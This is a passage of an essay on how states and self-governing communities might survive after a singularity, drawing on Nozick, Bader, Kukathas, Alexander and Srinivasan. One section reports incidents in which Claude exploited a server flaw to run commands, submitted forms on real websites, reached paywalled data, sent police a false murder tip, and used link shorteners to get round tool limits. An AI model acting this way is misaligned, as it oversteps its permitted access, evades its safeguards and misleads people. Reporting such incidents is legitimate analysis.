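The fifty US states govern themselves without being sovereign. Each has its own constitution, legislature, courts, police and taxes, and they differ on matters as serious as the death penalty. But federal law overrides theirs, and they cannot make treaties or turn away Americans from other states. They need the consent of Congress to keep troops other than their militias in peacetime, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that they cannot secede unilaterally. In the terms used here, they are clusters, self-governing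 groups under a superstate.

The comparison is imperfect because American states have some protection against the federal government. It cannot redraw a state's borders without that state's consent, and three quarters of the states must approve any change to the Constitution. These rules are partly enforceable because the federal government relies on people who live in the states to staff its offices and army. A singleton with machine soldiers and officials would not depend on its residents in this way. It might adopt a constitution, and a superintelligence might be built to want to keep its word, but no community under its rule could force it to.

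Rulers have often found local self-government inconvenient. Carneiro describes Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia, whose paramount chief left conquered chiefs in office. In the sixteenth century, one of these chiefs stopped paying tribute and broke away. Powhatan, who ruled much of coastal Virginia when the English arrived, had avoided this by replacing local chiefs with his brothers and sons. A secure singleton would have less need to do the same, because by definition it could put down any revolt. A singleton still establishing itself would have Powhatan's motive, and might destroy the variety it would later have reason to want.

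How much of a state would survive therefore depends on which powers the singleton left to it. France could keep its name, parliament, schools and most of its laws, but if it had no army and no right to refuse the singleton's orders, it would no longer be a state in the strict sense. It might not even be a state-like entity if it had lost control over who could enter, or relied on the singleton for all its defence, as the Order of Malta relies on Italy. A community that made its own laws, chose its own members and guarded its own computers, with the singleton stepping in only to prevent attacks on others, would still do nearly everything that states now do for their members.

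## Nozick's framework for utopia and communities under a common authority

Three decades before Bostrom suggested that a world authority might keep many different societies under it, Nozick described a similar arrangement in Part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He was trying to show that a minimal state could inspire people as well as protect them. Earlier in the book he had derived that state from private protection firms. In Part III he made a fresh start, setting aside his theory of rights and asking what the best possible world would be like.

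### Worlds that anyone can leave

Nozick asks readers to imagine the world they would most like to live in, with whatever inhabitants they please. Each inhabitant can also imagine a different world and move there, and so can the people they imagine. Some worlds will empty, but others may keep everyone. Nozick calls a world stable if no member can think of another that they would rather live in and that they believe would last. He calls a world that everyone is free to leave an association, and one that some people are not allowed to leave an "east-berlin".

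Because a stable association is one that would last, no group inside it can make all its own members better off by seceding. You might prefer a world in which you were absolute monarch, for example, but your subjects would be better off in the same world without you, so they would leave together. A related idea in game theory is the core, the set of outcomes that no group could improve on for itself by withdrawing.

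The same reasoning determines how much a member can ask for. Suppose that nine people enjoy benefits worth 100 in total, and would enjoy 112 if a tenth person joined and asked for nothing. They will admit her if she asks for no more than 12. If they offer her only 5, another group that would gain as much from her can offer 8, and a third can offer 11. The groups cannot collude to keep their offers low, because she can always imagine another group. The offers therefore rise to 12, the amount that the others gain from her presence. This is her marginal contribution, and it is the most she can demand from them.

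She may still get more out of membership than the others give up. She could value their company and conversation a great deal without the others giving up anything to provide them. Nozick uses this point to explain why few people would choose a world of inferiors who needed them badly. The members of an association can also agree unanimously on another rule, such as equal shares, and anyone who dislikes it can go elsewhere.

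People would end up in different utopias because they want different things. Nozick lists three dozen people, among them Moses, Buddha, Frank Sinatra and the anarchist Emma Goldman, and asks what single society would be best for them all, and whether it would be rural or urban, austere or luxurious, safe or dangerous. Shared values would not be enough to unite them, since two people who both care about safety and adventure may weigh them differently. Bader points out that if everybody wanted the same institutions, a single community would be the right result, so variety is not the aim in itself.

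Nozick did not prove that stable associations exist, and he gave an example in which they might not. Suppose that a community of $n$ members produces benefits of $n^2$ and divides them equally. Each member then gets $n$, so people leave every community for a larger one. These are economies of scale without limit, and in a finite population they would draw everybody into one community. The process stops earlier if larger groups also serve their members less well. If disagreement costs each member $n^2/100$, for example, each is left with

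$$n - \frac{n^2}{100},$$

which is highest at 50 members. The variety in Nozick's utopia therefore depends on the same balance between shared costs and differing wants that limits the size of countries in the economists' models.

### Moving costs and coercion

Nozick calls the real-world counterpart of these imagined worlds the framework. It is a common setting in which people can found communities, join those that will have them, and leave. He lists four ways it falls short of the model. People cannot create the neighbours they would like. Communities affect one another, so they need defence and a way to settle disputes. Learning about other communities and moving to them is expensive. Some communities will also try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

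Two of the gaps, moving costs and coercion, mean that a stable community's members are not necessarily content. Suppose a member values her present community at 70 and another community at 90, and moving costs 30. Moving would leave her with $90 - 30 = 60$, so she stays. Everyone around her may be in the same position, and the community will then look stable even though all its members would rather live elsewhere. If the cost falls to 10, moving is worth 80 and she leaves.

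The moving cost also gives her community power over her. If moving costs 30, the community can raise her dues by almost 10 before leaving becomes worthwhile. If moving costs 10, it would have to offer her at least 10 more to keep her. *Robert Nozick's Framework For Utopia* (2009), on the blog Let Thousand Nations Bloom, uses "entrapment" to mean the power to keep people from leaving, and treats it as a matter of degree. A citizen who cannot emigrate is less trapped than a slave but more trapped than someone who can leave for the price of a ticket. The author thinks the degree of entrapment matters more than how bad a place is, because people who can leave a bad place don't have to endure it.

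Whether people move depends on what they believe as well as on what is true. Borders, in *Subversive Innovation*, quotes a management consultant's rule that people switch systems when they think the benefits of switching, minus the cost, outweigh the benefits of staying. He warns that the people who run an existing system can respond by raising that cost or spreading doubts about the alternative, without improving anything. In the example, if the member were persuaded that the other community was worth only 75, she would stay even if moving cost just 10.

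Free movement is not always enough, either. Suppose a hundred people each value their current community at 70. Each would value a new settlement at 90 if they all went, but at 20 if he or she went alone. They may all stay because nobody wants to go first. Bader counts such coordination failures, along with false beliefs and weakness of will, among the reasons a stable community may not be anyone's utopia.

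Coercion more directly breaks the link between where people stay and what they want. In the model, one association can affect another only by attracting its members. A real community can invade its neighbours or stop its own members from leaving, and when people stay because of a threat, their staying does not show what they want. The framework therefore needs police, which the model does not, and most of the argument about its politics concerns how much they would have to do.

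### Which costs a singularity would change

A mind that runs as software could travel as a file. It could also send a copy of itself to try out a community and report back, which would make it easier to learn what life there is like. Automated construction could make new habitats so cheap that a few hundred dissenters might found a community that today would need a government's budget.

Longer lives would make the remaining costs easier to bear. If the values of 70 and 90 are yearly and the moving cost of 30 is incurred once, moving gains 20 a year and makes up for the cost in eighteen months. Someone who expected to live for centuries would have little reason to hesitate. But this assumes that the new community stays the same. If communities changed every few months, the new one could lose its advantage before the gains had made up for the cost of moving.

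Copying also makes it harder to say when someone has left. The original is no better off if it stays while a copy leaves, and a community that secretly keeps a copy of a departing member has not really let that member go. A right of exit for software would have to include a right to take or delete every copy, and somebody would have to search the community's computers to check for compliance.

Other barriers to leaving a community could grow. Minds that redesigned themselves in different directions might lose the ability to understand each other, so joining a new community could require rebuilding one's memory or motives. Enough rebuilding would turn the newcomer into a different person. Owners might also have claimed all the accessible matter and energy. Leaving is easy while there is unclaimed land, as it was for defeated villages in Carneiro's Amazonia. Once everything has an owner, a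 dissenter needs a host and has to accept the host's terms.

Newcomers might have little to offer in return. Nozick let each person imagine only a finite number of inhabitants, because a market with infinite supply and infinite demand has no definite price. Easy copying would bring the real world closer to unlimited supply. If a community needs one good navigator and a million identical ones apply, each can demand almost nothing because the community can replace any of them with another. Members would keep the right to leave but lose most of the bargaining power it gives them in Nozick's model.

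A singularity would probably reduce the physical and engineering obstacles to moving between communities, but it could increase those that depend on other agents, who may refuse to release a member, admit a newcomer, or sell a place to live. A common authority could reduce some of these obstacles, but only by overruling the communities that impose them.

### Bader's critique

Nozick held that the framework is equivalent to the minimal state, but he was not explicit about how he reached this conclusion. Bader reconstructs three versions of the argument and thinks none succeeds on its own.

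The first version is that the minimal state inspires because it recreates the model on Earth. Each community within it can be somebody's utopia, which makes the whole a "meta-utopia". Bader accepts that people will find their own communities inspiring, but he sees no reason why they would all be inspired by the framework that contains them. Someone who dislikes variety, or who doesn't care whether others live as they choose, would find little to admire in it. A more extensive state that left room for experiments would also be a meta-utopia.

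He finds the second version more promising. Any state that does more than keep the peace will rule out some community that somebody might want, so the minimal state is the most extensive one compatible with every utopia. Even people who want to impose their way of life on everyone, whom Nozick calls imperialists, can run their own community on their own principles, because the framework forbids them only from conquering others.

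This second argument sets an upper limit on the state but no lower limit, so a weaker state, or none at all, might do as well. It requires an authority to stop communities from seizing each other's assets, but contains no theory of property to determine who owns them. It also tests only whether people are content with their community now, not how they became content. A government could pass the test by brainwashing or killing everyone who was dissatisfied, because stability depends only on the preferences of people who are still alive.

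In the third version, the framework is the best means of finding or approaching utopia. Nozick distinguished design devices, by which planners work out one ideal society in advance, from filter devices, which try many candidates and discard those that fail. He thought people were too complicated for design and compared utopian planners to cavemen deciding on the best society for all time. Under the framework, people would leave bad communities and copy good ones. They could also revive an old idea if conditions changed, which biological evolution cannot easily do.

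According to Bader, whether this favours a minimal state depends on the facts. People might experiment too little unless a government paid them to. If moving costs trapped people, a state that subsidised them might bring more people closer to their ideal. An argument based only on overall results also cannot rule out forcing a reluctant member to stay in a community that would collapse without her, because this could in some cases satisfy more people than letting her go.

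The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument from experiment a larger role. It treats the framework mainly as a way of discovering how people want to live, and suggests that this purpose could justify restraining imperialists without appealing to rights, because conquest cuts the experiment short. Bader thinks this reading mistakes Nozick's purpose. He notes that Nozick introduced the argument for readers who believed, wrongly as Nozick thought, that one kind of society was best for everyone.

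Nozick's framework does not guarantee that the authority would remain small, which is its most important gap for a forecast. He showed at most that people with different ideals could all accept a minimal authority. An authority strong enough to stop every invasion would be strong enough to do much else, and he admitted that he had nothing special to add to the standard literature on how to control it.

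### Members who cannot simply leave

Children do not choose the community they grow up in. Nozick thought they should somehow learn about the alternatives, but recognised that a strict community might not want its young people to know about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He noted that the problem still needed work.

Newly made minds are a harder case. Nozick saw that his model would fail if people could imagine inhabitants whose greatest desire was to serve them. Such inhabitants would be slaves and would never leave, because they would believe no better world was possible. He therefore ruled out imagining inhabitants with a built-in desire to live in that particular world or to obey a particular person. He also ruled out imagining them with an upbringing that the designer knew would produce such a desire.

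Nozick's thought experiment can simply stipulate a ban on making minds devoted to a particular community, but a real authority would have to enforce it. A community that could manufacture minds would have a strong incentive to make them loyal, and giving those minds the freedom to leave would not weaken their loyalty. The authority would have to inspect how each community designed and trained its new members, and decide which preferences were acceptable. Every new mind has to start with some preferences, which somebody must choose or leave to chance. One possible rule, following Nozick's, would let makers choose general traits such as curiosity or patience but not devotion to a named community. Even that would be difficult to police, because general traits can favour a particular community in practice.

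In a footnote on genetic engineering, Nozick preferred a "genetic supermarket", where parents chose their children's traits within moral limits, to any central decision about what future people should be like. But the same freedom would let a community choose what its future members would be like, and whoever set the moral limits would be making part of the central decision he hoped to avoid.

Adults can also be trapped in a community. Nozick made the central authority responsible for protecting the right to leave, but he also listed claims that a community might have against someone who left. It may have paid for her education on the understanding that she would use it there, or she may be abandoning a family or fleeing punishment for a crime. Bader finds a contradiction here, because a community may hold a member to a contract she signed freely under Nozick's theory of rights, yet every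 day she stays against her will is a failure under his utopian argument, whatever she signed.

A natural compromise is to let people leave even if they are in debt, but have the debt follow them. However, a community could set the debt so high that nobody could pay it. To prevent this, an authority would have to judge whether contracts between communities and their members were fair. Very long lives make the problem worse, because a promise to stay for life is a far larger commitment for a mind that might last a million years than for a person with fifty years left.

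Communities also change after people join them. Nozick conceded that it is more reasonable to tell people not to join a place they dislike than to tell them to leave one where they have spent their lives. He suggested that members insist, before joining, on a contract that would compensate them if the rules changed. Such a contract would work best for members who could foresee which changes to insure against, but by definition few people could foresee them during a singularity.

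### Unequal starting points

In Nozick's model, even a person with nothing can create a world by imagining it. In reality, founding a community takes resources, and the framework does not guarantee that any existing community will admit a newcomer. Someone who lacks those resources and is not accepted elsewhere therefore has the right to leave a community but nowhere to go.

Nozick would not have said that such a person was coerced. Earlier in the book, he imagines 26 women and 26 men who all rank one another in the same order. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last two must marry each other or nobody. He argues that their choice is still voluntary because the others acted within their rights. He applies the same reasoning to a worker who must accept a job or starve. By this standard, a mind that sold itself into permanent service in exchange for the electricity it needed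 to keep running would have chosen freely, as long as the owners of the electricity had acquired it justly.

Much depends on that last condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick thought past injustices might require rough payments from groups that had probably gained from them to groups that had probably lost. If a few companies or governments took most of the solar system during a singularity, whoever ran the framework afterwards would have to decide whether those holdings were legitimate. An authority that only protected existing property would make that distribution permanent.

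The authority could instead give every mind a minimum share of energy and computing, or maintain a community that accepted anyone. Either policy would make the freedom to leave a community more useful, but would go beyond a minimal state. A fixed share for every mind would also reward whoever made the most copies, so the authority would need a rule about copying.

### How much the common authority has to do

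Some authority is needed to prevent harm between communities unless every community can defend itself. Nozick's central body would prevent communities from invading each other and settle quarrels that they could not resolve peacefully. That is enough for raids and thefts, which have an identifiable victim, but less adequate for dangerous research, which harms nobody until something escapes. An authority that waited for an invasion would act too late. Yudkowsky made essentially this objection to Sandberg's federation.

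Writers who have developed similar ideas since Nozick disagree about how strong the authority should be. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas wanted it to be weak. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he compared a free society to a group of islands, with competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy. Its basic principle is freedom of association. Norton (2003) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that Kukathas would give minority groups no special rights but would let them run themselves illiberally, because members who dislike it can leave. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes that he is openly sympathetic to some forms of anarchism but does not rule out a role for the state.

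Kukathas accepted that his position meant tolerating groups that left their children unschooled or denied them conventional medicine, because he thought an authority with the power to correct such groups was more dangerous than the groups themselves. The weakness of this position is that a right of exit is nearly worthless to someone who has never heard of the outside world and has no skills that anyone there wants.

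The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the authority much more to do. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), he imagined groups settling an empty archipelago, each founding the society it wanted, under a world government called UniGov. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, by the blogger unifixion, describes UniGov's mandate as very narrow: it makes sure that every society respects the right of exit, and may override a society's sovereignty to do so.

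That narrow purpose requires wide powers. UniGov has to stop wars and deal with pollution that crosses borders. It has to ensure that children everywhere know about other communities and can leave. It also has to discourage people from getting an expensive education in a high-tax community and then moving to a low-tax one, and Alexander suggests that it might tax those who do. Some of these duties conflict. For instance, each community may decide how much outside information it admits, but none may keep its children from learning that they could live elsewhere.

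| | Kukathas | Nozick | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to leave | Yes, even if leaving is very hard | Enforced, subject to debts and contracts | Enforced, with active help |
| Children | Mostly left to the group | Should learn of alternatives; method unsettled | Must learn of alternatives |
| Central authority | Weak, with overlapping jurisdictions | Prevents invasion and settles disputes | World government with taxing power |

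Kukathas's weak authority has an advantage among human beings because no community has ever completely controlled what its children grow up to want. Dissenters appear in every generation, and some find a way out even when their elders tell them nothing. A singularity could remove this advantage, since a community that designed its members could prevent dissent from arising. For the right of exit to mean anything to members designed this way, the authority would need at least the powers of UniGov, including access to the places where communities make new members.

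Those powers would also make the authority more dangerous, because if it could inspect the design of every mind, it could alter the designs to suit itself. Kukathas's fear of the remedy applies more strongly here than it did to school inspectors. An authority powerful enough to protect members from their communities may always be a danger to the communities themselves.

### When a cluster is state-like

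Many of the associations inside such a framework would not be states in any useful sense. A chess club has rules and chooses its members, but they can leave freely, and the most it can do to someone who breaks the rules is expel them. It would not become state-like by lasting a long time or mattering a great deal to its members.

A kibbutz, one of Israel's collective farming communities, comes closer. Its members share property under common rules, and anyone who refuses to share must leave. Nozick thought a community could legitimately require this although a nation could not, partly because a community's members live face to face and may own their land jointly. (About 6% of Israeli adults lived in a kibbutz in the 1970s, which he took as a rough measure of how many people would choose socialism if they had an attractive alternative.) But kibbutzim rely on the Israeli army and courts, so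 they fall short for the same reason as the Order of Malta.

A cluster becomes state-like when it has its own law, decides who belongs, and can defend itself. Ten thousand software minds that jointly owned a data centre would be state-like if they punished members who broke their laws, screened applicants, and kept intruders out, even if a higher authority had the final say on the use of force.

If the common authority guarantees everyone's right to leave, the cluster cannot forbid departures, but it can still set the procedure for leaving, collect debts and decide whether a former member may return. Most democracies today let their citizens emigrate and are still considered states. The chess club is not a state because it has no means of enforcement, and making resignation difficult would not turn it into one.

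The body that enforces the framework passes the same test. It makes rules that bind every community, such as bans on invasion and on holding members captive. It decides which communities it protects, and it has enough force to defeat those that disobey. Because it also claims the final say on force throughout its domain, it is a state, even if its founders call it something else. People under it can choose their community but, as Bader points out, not their framework. If it covered everyone and could defeat any challenge, it would be a singleton.

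Nozick left open whether there would be a single central authority. Borders mentions a coalition, a confederation and a set of agreed protocols as alternatives, and regards the choice among them as largely a distraction. The choice matters less to the survival of states than it seems. A league of communities that jointly enforced the rules would be state-like, and so would a network of protection firms that could make its members obey. If nobody enforced the rules, each community would have to defend itself and would therefore be state-like instead. The framework could do without any state-like body only if nobody ever wanted to invade, steal or keep a member captive, in which case the framework would hardly be needed.

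A cluster that left all its defence to the centre would be in the position of a kibbutz. How much it could leave to the centre would depend on how quickly attacks happened. A distant authority can punish an invasion that takes weeks, and perhaps reverse it. But an intruder who copies a mind's memory in a fraction of a second will have finished before a signal reaches the nearest police, and no later judgment can guarantee that every copy has been deleted. Communities of software would therefore have to guard against intruders themselves, even under an authority strong enough to overrule them all.

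## Why autonomous entities would limit whom they connect to

According to the argument for state-like units, autonomous entities would need to practice selective networking after a singularity, whatever else they wanted. This means choosing which other entities to exchange goods, information or members with, and on what terms. For example, software minds that guard their own computers have to decide what to let in.

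An entity that practises selective networking can turn away most applicants and still have thousands of partners, so it is not isolated. Selective networking is also broader than trade policy, which covers only what a government's residents buy from and sell to foreigners. It extends to ideas, software and newcomers, and a single mind can practise it. The line between selective networking and censorship is less clear. Someone who deletes a suspicious attachment unread censors nobody, but a government that blocks a foreign website decides for people who might have wanted to read it. When a group filters messages for its members, some members will want what it blocks, and for them the filter is censorship.

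### What a connection can cost

Connected groups benefit from a wider division of labour and tend to stay ahead of isolated ones. But a link that carries designs and ideas can also carry hostile code or skilled manipulation. A visitor might copy a mind without its consent. New members also gain a claim on the group's energy and computing power, and they can multiply.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann expect hostile code to become more dangerous as machine intelligence grows. They argue that even if developers securely confine the first artificial general intelligence, knowledge of how to build one will spread, and somebody will release one. Such systems will often find the weaknesses in whatever they encounter and invent ways to exploit them. Attackers do not have to be clever themselves. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, was among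 the most sophisticated of its time, but once people understood how it worked, much less able attackers could reuse it.

An invented example shows why an entity might filter its links. Suppose a link with an outsider is worth $10,000 a year, one outsider in a thousand will attack during the year, and an attack costs $50 million. The expected loss from attacks is $50,000 per link, so an entity that accepts everyone loses $40,000 on each link and would do better to accept nobody. Now suppose a check costs $2,000 and catches nine attackers in ten. The expected loss falls to about $5,000, and each link to an outsider who passes is worth about $3,000 a year.

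More intelligent outsiders would be more dangerous but would also have more to offer. If a brilliant partner were worth $100,000 a year and twice as likely to attack, the entity would break even without any check. The danger also depends more on the gap between the two sides than on the level of either, since better attackers may meet better defenders. An entity that has fallen behind is most at risk, but it also has the most to gain from contact. It still has a reason to be careful, because it can replace a lost trading partner but may never recover from an attack that changes its goals.

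### Two restrictions in October 2026

Some organisations already restrict their connections because of AI. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers before journals review them, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained that people could once write papers only so fast, and volunteer moderators dealt with the few who far exceeded the usual limit. AI removed that limit. The archive received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. It had already tightened its rules on who could take part, as Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing one, and in May the archive announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written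 work.

Submissions rose again in October, by about 4%, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) had predicted that large collaborations would get round it by taking turns to submit. One month of figures is not enough to tell how many papers would have arrived without the limit. But at two papers each, at least 21,000 people must have submitted, so most of the papers cannot have come from a handful of prolific authors.

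The case supports the premise in one respect, by showing that machine output that takes little effort to produce can make openness too burdensome for an institution founded to be open. It is weak evidence about hostile outsiders, since most of these authors mean no harm. The limit also turns away good papers with the bad, and Avasthi (2026) objects that it matches the time volunteers have rather than the amount of science people are doing. The archive is also not a state, although it now has an admission rule, a quota and a form of expulsion.

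Anthropic restricted its own model's access to outside systems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the model, Claude, had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and reached data that was behind a token or a fee. In July, one version of Claude sent the police a false tip about a murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam. Anthropic had already cut off internet access for some of its riskiest cybersecurity tests. In October it did the same for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet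 sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

Claude sometimes used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetched webpages for it. This matters for the design of borders because an operator who cannot trust a selective filter may have to close the whole channel, at least for a while. A community of software minds might also have to restrain its own members in this way if it wanted its neighbours to keep dealing with it. But Claude did not choose to disconnect, so the case does not show an autonomous entity selecting its partners. Anthropic said the incidents had minimal impact, and it went on selling access to Claude over the internet.

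### Sharing the work of vetting

Checking outsiders is wasteful if each entity does it separately. Suppose 1,000 entities all want to deal with the same 200 outsiders. Separate checking would take 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 checks. If the entities instead form a group that checks each member and each outsider once, they need 1,000 + 200 = 1,200.

Sharing can also make a thorough check affordable. In the earlier example, a check that cost $6,000 instead of $2,000 would turn the $3,000 gain into a $1,000 loss. If a thousand members split the cost, each would pay $6.

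Members can rely on one another's checks only if they give up some independence. They need a common admission rule, because an outsider whom 999 members refuse could still enter through the thousandth. They also need a way to expel, because someone who was harmless when checked may change later. Finally, they need a shared defence, because an attacker who passes the common check can reach everyone and may refuse to leave. A group with all of this makes binding rules, controls who belongs and defends itself, so it meets the test for a state-like cluster even if its members only wanted to save money on security.

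The weakness of the arrangement is that one breached member can expose all the others. Suppose that attackers have one chance in a thousand of breaking into any particular member in a year. In a group of 1,000, the chance that they break into at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

In a group of 50, it is about 5%. Let $C$ be the yearly cost of vetting the outsiders, and let $d$ be the expected loss that each member adds for everyone in the group. With $n$ members, each bears roughly $C/n + dn$, which is lowest at

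$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{d}}.$$

Vetting 200 outsiders at $2,000 each costs $400,000, which the group's members split. Each added member also raises every other member's expected loss from breaches by $d$. If $d$ is $1,000, the total cost per member is lowest in a group of 20, and if $d$ is $10, it is lowest in a group of 200. So shared vetting leads to large units only where a breach does not spread easily.

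Internal partitions can help. A group could screen outsiders jointly but keep its members' memories and machines separate, as bulkheads keep a leak in one part of a ship from flooding the rest. If partitions reduced $d$ a hundredfold, the best size would be ten times larger. But somebody has to decide who may cross each partition, so a large group built this way would resemble a federation of small ones.

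Members will also disagree about whom to admit. A cautious member may want to exclude a brilliant but erratic outsider whom an ambitious member wants to meet. Under a common rule, one of the two members has to give way or leave. This is the heterogeneity cost that limits the size of countries, and it would add to the pressure for smaller groups.

### Filtering without a single border

A private certifier could provide the same saving in checks without anything like a state. It would also make 1,200 checks, one for each of the 1,000 entities and 200 outsiders, and each entity could then decide whose certificates to accept.

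Web browsers already rely on certifiers, companies that vouch for a website's identity. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch certifier DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped accepting the firm's certificates, and it went bankrupt within weeks, without an army or common government having to expel it. But by then somebody had used a false certificate to spy on people in Iran. Certification therefore has the same weakness as the shared border. Everyone who trusts a certifier is exposed when it fails, and the certifier is penalized only after the harm is done.

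Reputation systems, in which entities share their experience of past dealings, work less well against large-scale harm. They suit frequent small transactions because a cheat loses more in future business than it gains from any one customer. An entity that expects to win everything from a single theft does not need future business. Software could also abandon a bad name and start under a new one, or have its copies recommend each other. And if minds redesign themselves every few weeks, last year's record is poor evidence of how they will behave.

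A protocol can limit what a connection can do, so that it matters less who is at the other end. In the example with invented figures, if a protocol cut the damage from an attack to $5 million from $50 million, the expected loss would fall to $5,000 and an unchecked link would be worth $5,000 a year. Peterson and her co-authors favour this approach and recommend capability-based security, in which a program can use a file or device only if it holds a specific permission that it cannot forge. A program hired to translate a document could open that document and nothing else.

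Most of these techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s, and Peterson and colleagues think they would be adequate if society could rebuild its computer systems on them from scratch. But an industry worth trillions of dollars already runs on weaker foundations. They suggest growing secure systems alongside the old ones until they can take over, much as building codes make owners strengthen a building against earthquakes when they renovate it. They do not expect a major breach to speed this up, because governments and companies would probably respond by putting more effort into familiar methods that do not work.

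Entities could also belong to different groups for different purposes, with no single border that applied to every purpose. Countries already do this. Norway is outside the European Union but inside its single market, the Schengen area of passport-free travel, and NATO. Ireland is in the Union but in neither Schengen nor NATO. A software mind might likewise trade through one network, keep its backups with another and rely on a third for defence.

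Separate borders for different purposes would last only if an intruder who got through one could not then get through the others. A country can import grain without admitting voters or soldiers. For software entities, however, goods, conversation and newcomers all arrive as data over the same wires. If a seller can hide code in a design and use it to take over the buyer's computer, then admitting the seller for trade admits it for everything, and a single guarded border makes sense. Better computer security would make each entity safer, but it would also weaken this part of the case for state-like units, because secure computers could keep the purposes apart.

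Protocols might still need to be backed by force. Peterson and her co-authors propose a defence against weapons built by advanced nanotechnology: a network of automated monitors that watch each other as well as everyone else, and act physically against any monitor that malfunctions. Its design would be public, and all parties would deploy it at the same time so that nobody gained an advantage. They want to avoid central control, yet they write that the system would "create and maintain an effective monopoly of force". That is close to Weber's description of a state, although no single organisation would be in charge.

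### The network state

Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, has proposed that online communities turn themselves into states. *On Network States*, part of his book *The Network State*, describes the stages. Founders begin with a "startup society", an online community formed around a moral principle that the rest of the world rejects. It becomes a network union when its members can act together. It then crowdfunds homes, offices and shops around the world and links them through the internet into an archipelago. It becomes a network state when an existing government recognises it diplomatically.

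Applicants to the community might have to show in writing that they share its values, or point to a career that demonstrates it. Money alone would not get them in. They sign a "social smart contract" that gives an administrator limited power over their digital property. If a member misbehaves, an online trial could freeze their deposit and lock them out of every door the community owns. Srinivasan justifies the founder's authority on the grounds that members can leave whenever they like. He compares it to the authority of the head of Ford over employees, who are free to resign, but admits that this reasoning is harder to apply to a company like Google, which people can hardly avoid.

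Under the plan, one login would serve as the border for nearly everything, including friendship, property, records and access to buildings. But the community would have no police for a long time, because Srinivasan leaves physical crime to the surrounding country until the network state is recognized. After that, the network state might take over enforcement, perhaps with robots. Before recognition, it would make rules and control entry but not defend itself, so it would not be state-like. In Spruk's terms, it would seek recognition before it had most of the capacity to govern.

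The community would publish a running census on a blockchain to persuade a government to recognise it, proving, for example, that it had 10,000 residents and an income of a billion dollars a year. Srinivasan compares recognition to listing a company on a stock exchange. The comparison is too favourable, because an exchange earns fees from the companies it lists, while a government that recognises a network state may be creating a rival that competes for its taxpayers.

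Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, liked much of the idea but criticised parts of it in 2022. He thought it gave founders too much power beyond the early stages and worried that network states might serve only the wealthy. He also pointed out that leaving a country does nothing about dangers that cross borders. This criticism is close to Yudkowsky's objection to Sandberg's federation, and a good admission rule would not resolve it.

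No government appears to have recognised a network state so far. Existing projects have found it easier to gather people than to gain autonomy. In 2023 Buterin helped bring together about 200 people for two months on the coast of Montenegro, in an experiment called Zuzalu. Srinivasan opened his Network School in 2024 in Malaysia, near Singapore, where Malaysian law applies. Próspera, a private city on the Honduran island of Roatán, came closer to having its own law, under a statute that let special zones write many of their own regulations. The Honduran Congress repealed the statute in 2022, and the country's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the zones were unconstitutional. The company behind Próspera responded to the repeal by claiming nearly $11 billion under a trade treaty, so its main defence against Honduras depended on an agreement between states.

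### Minds that could verify each other

Entities need borders against strangers partly because they cannot tell which strangers are safe. Very capable minds might be able to tell. Unlike people, two programs could show each other their code, or each could run a copy of the other in a sealed environment and observe it. If a check cost $1 and caught 999 attackers in 1,000, almost every link in the earlier example would be worth having. Entities could then connect to nearly everyone and would have little reason to share a border.

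Sandberg's worry that some threats are undecidable is less of an obstacle here than it was for a guardian that had to judge every possible mind, because a mind that wants partners can limit itself to designs that others know how to check.

The inspection itself is riskier, because a mind that shows its code to a stranger gives the stranger what it would need to make a copy or plan an attack. The two sides could use an automated inspector that reported only whether the code met agreed conditions. Peterson and colleagues describe monitoring of this kind, in which nobody sees the information unless it sets off a tripwire that everyone has accepted beforehand. They cite Thinthread, an early experiment at the US National Security Agency that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to connect the person with serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before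 the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked those protections. Such a safeguard lasts only as long as whoever runs the system chooses to keep it, so the two minds would also have to trust the inspector's operator.

Code that looks honest is also not enough, because the stranger might show one program and run another, so the inspector would have to examine its hardware too. The stranger might also rewrite itself an hour later. And a slow mind may be unable to understand the code of a much faster one, so inspection could fail against the most dangerous strangers.

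Even if autonomous entities knew each other's intentions perfectly, they would still have reasons to filter their connections, because harm can be unintended. Anthropic found that many of Claude's unwanted actions came from ambiguous or impossible tasks that it kept trying to complete instead of stopping. Researchers who overload an archive with papers are mostly trying to advance their careers. A well-meaning visitor can carry hostile code without knowing it. Two minds that understand each other perfectly may also want the same supply of energy.

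Verification might also create a border between minds that could prove their intentions and those that could not. The first group would have good reason to deal with each other and refuse everyone else, including humans, who have no source code to show. The group would have to agree on what counted as proof and exclude any member that altered itself without being checked again.

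## Whether today's nation-states would carry over

A group of software minds that admitted only members it could verify might resemble a state, but it would not be a continuation of an existing country such as Japan or Brazil. The reasons for expecting bounded, rule-making units after a singularity apply equally to new and existing ones, so whether today's countries would survive depends on other evidence. Their main advantage is that they would already be in place when the change began. They hold nearly all the land, heavy weapons, prisons and courts, and they recognise one another. A new kind of unit would have to take these things from them, buy them or manage without them.

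### How often states die

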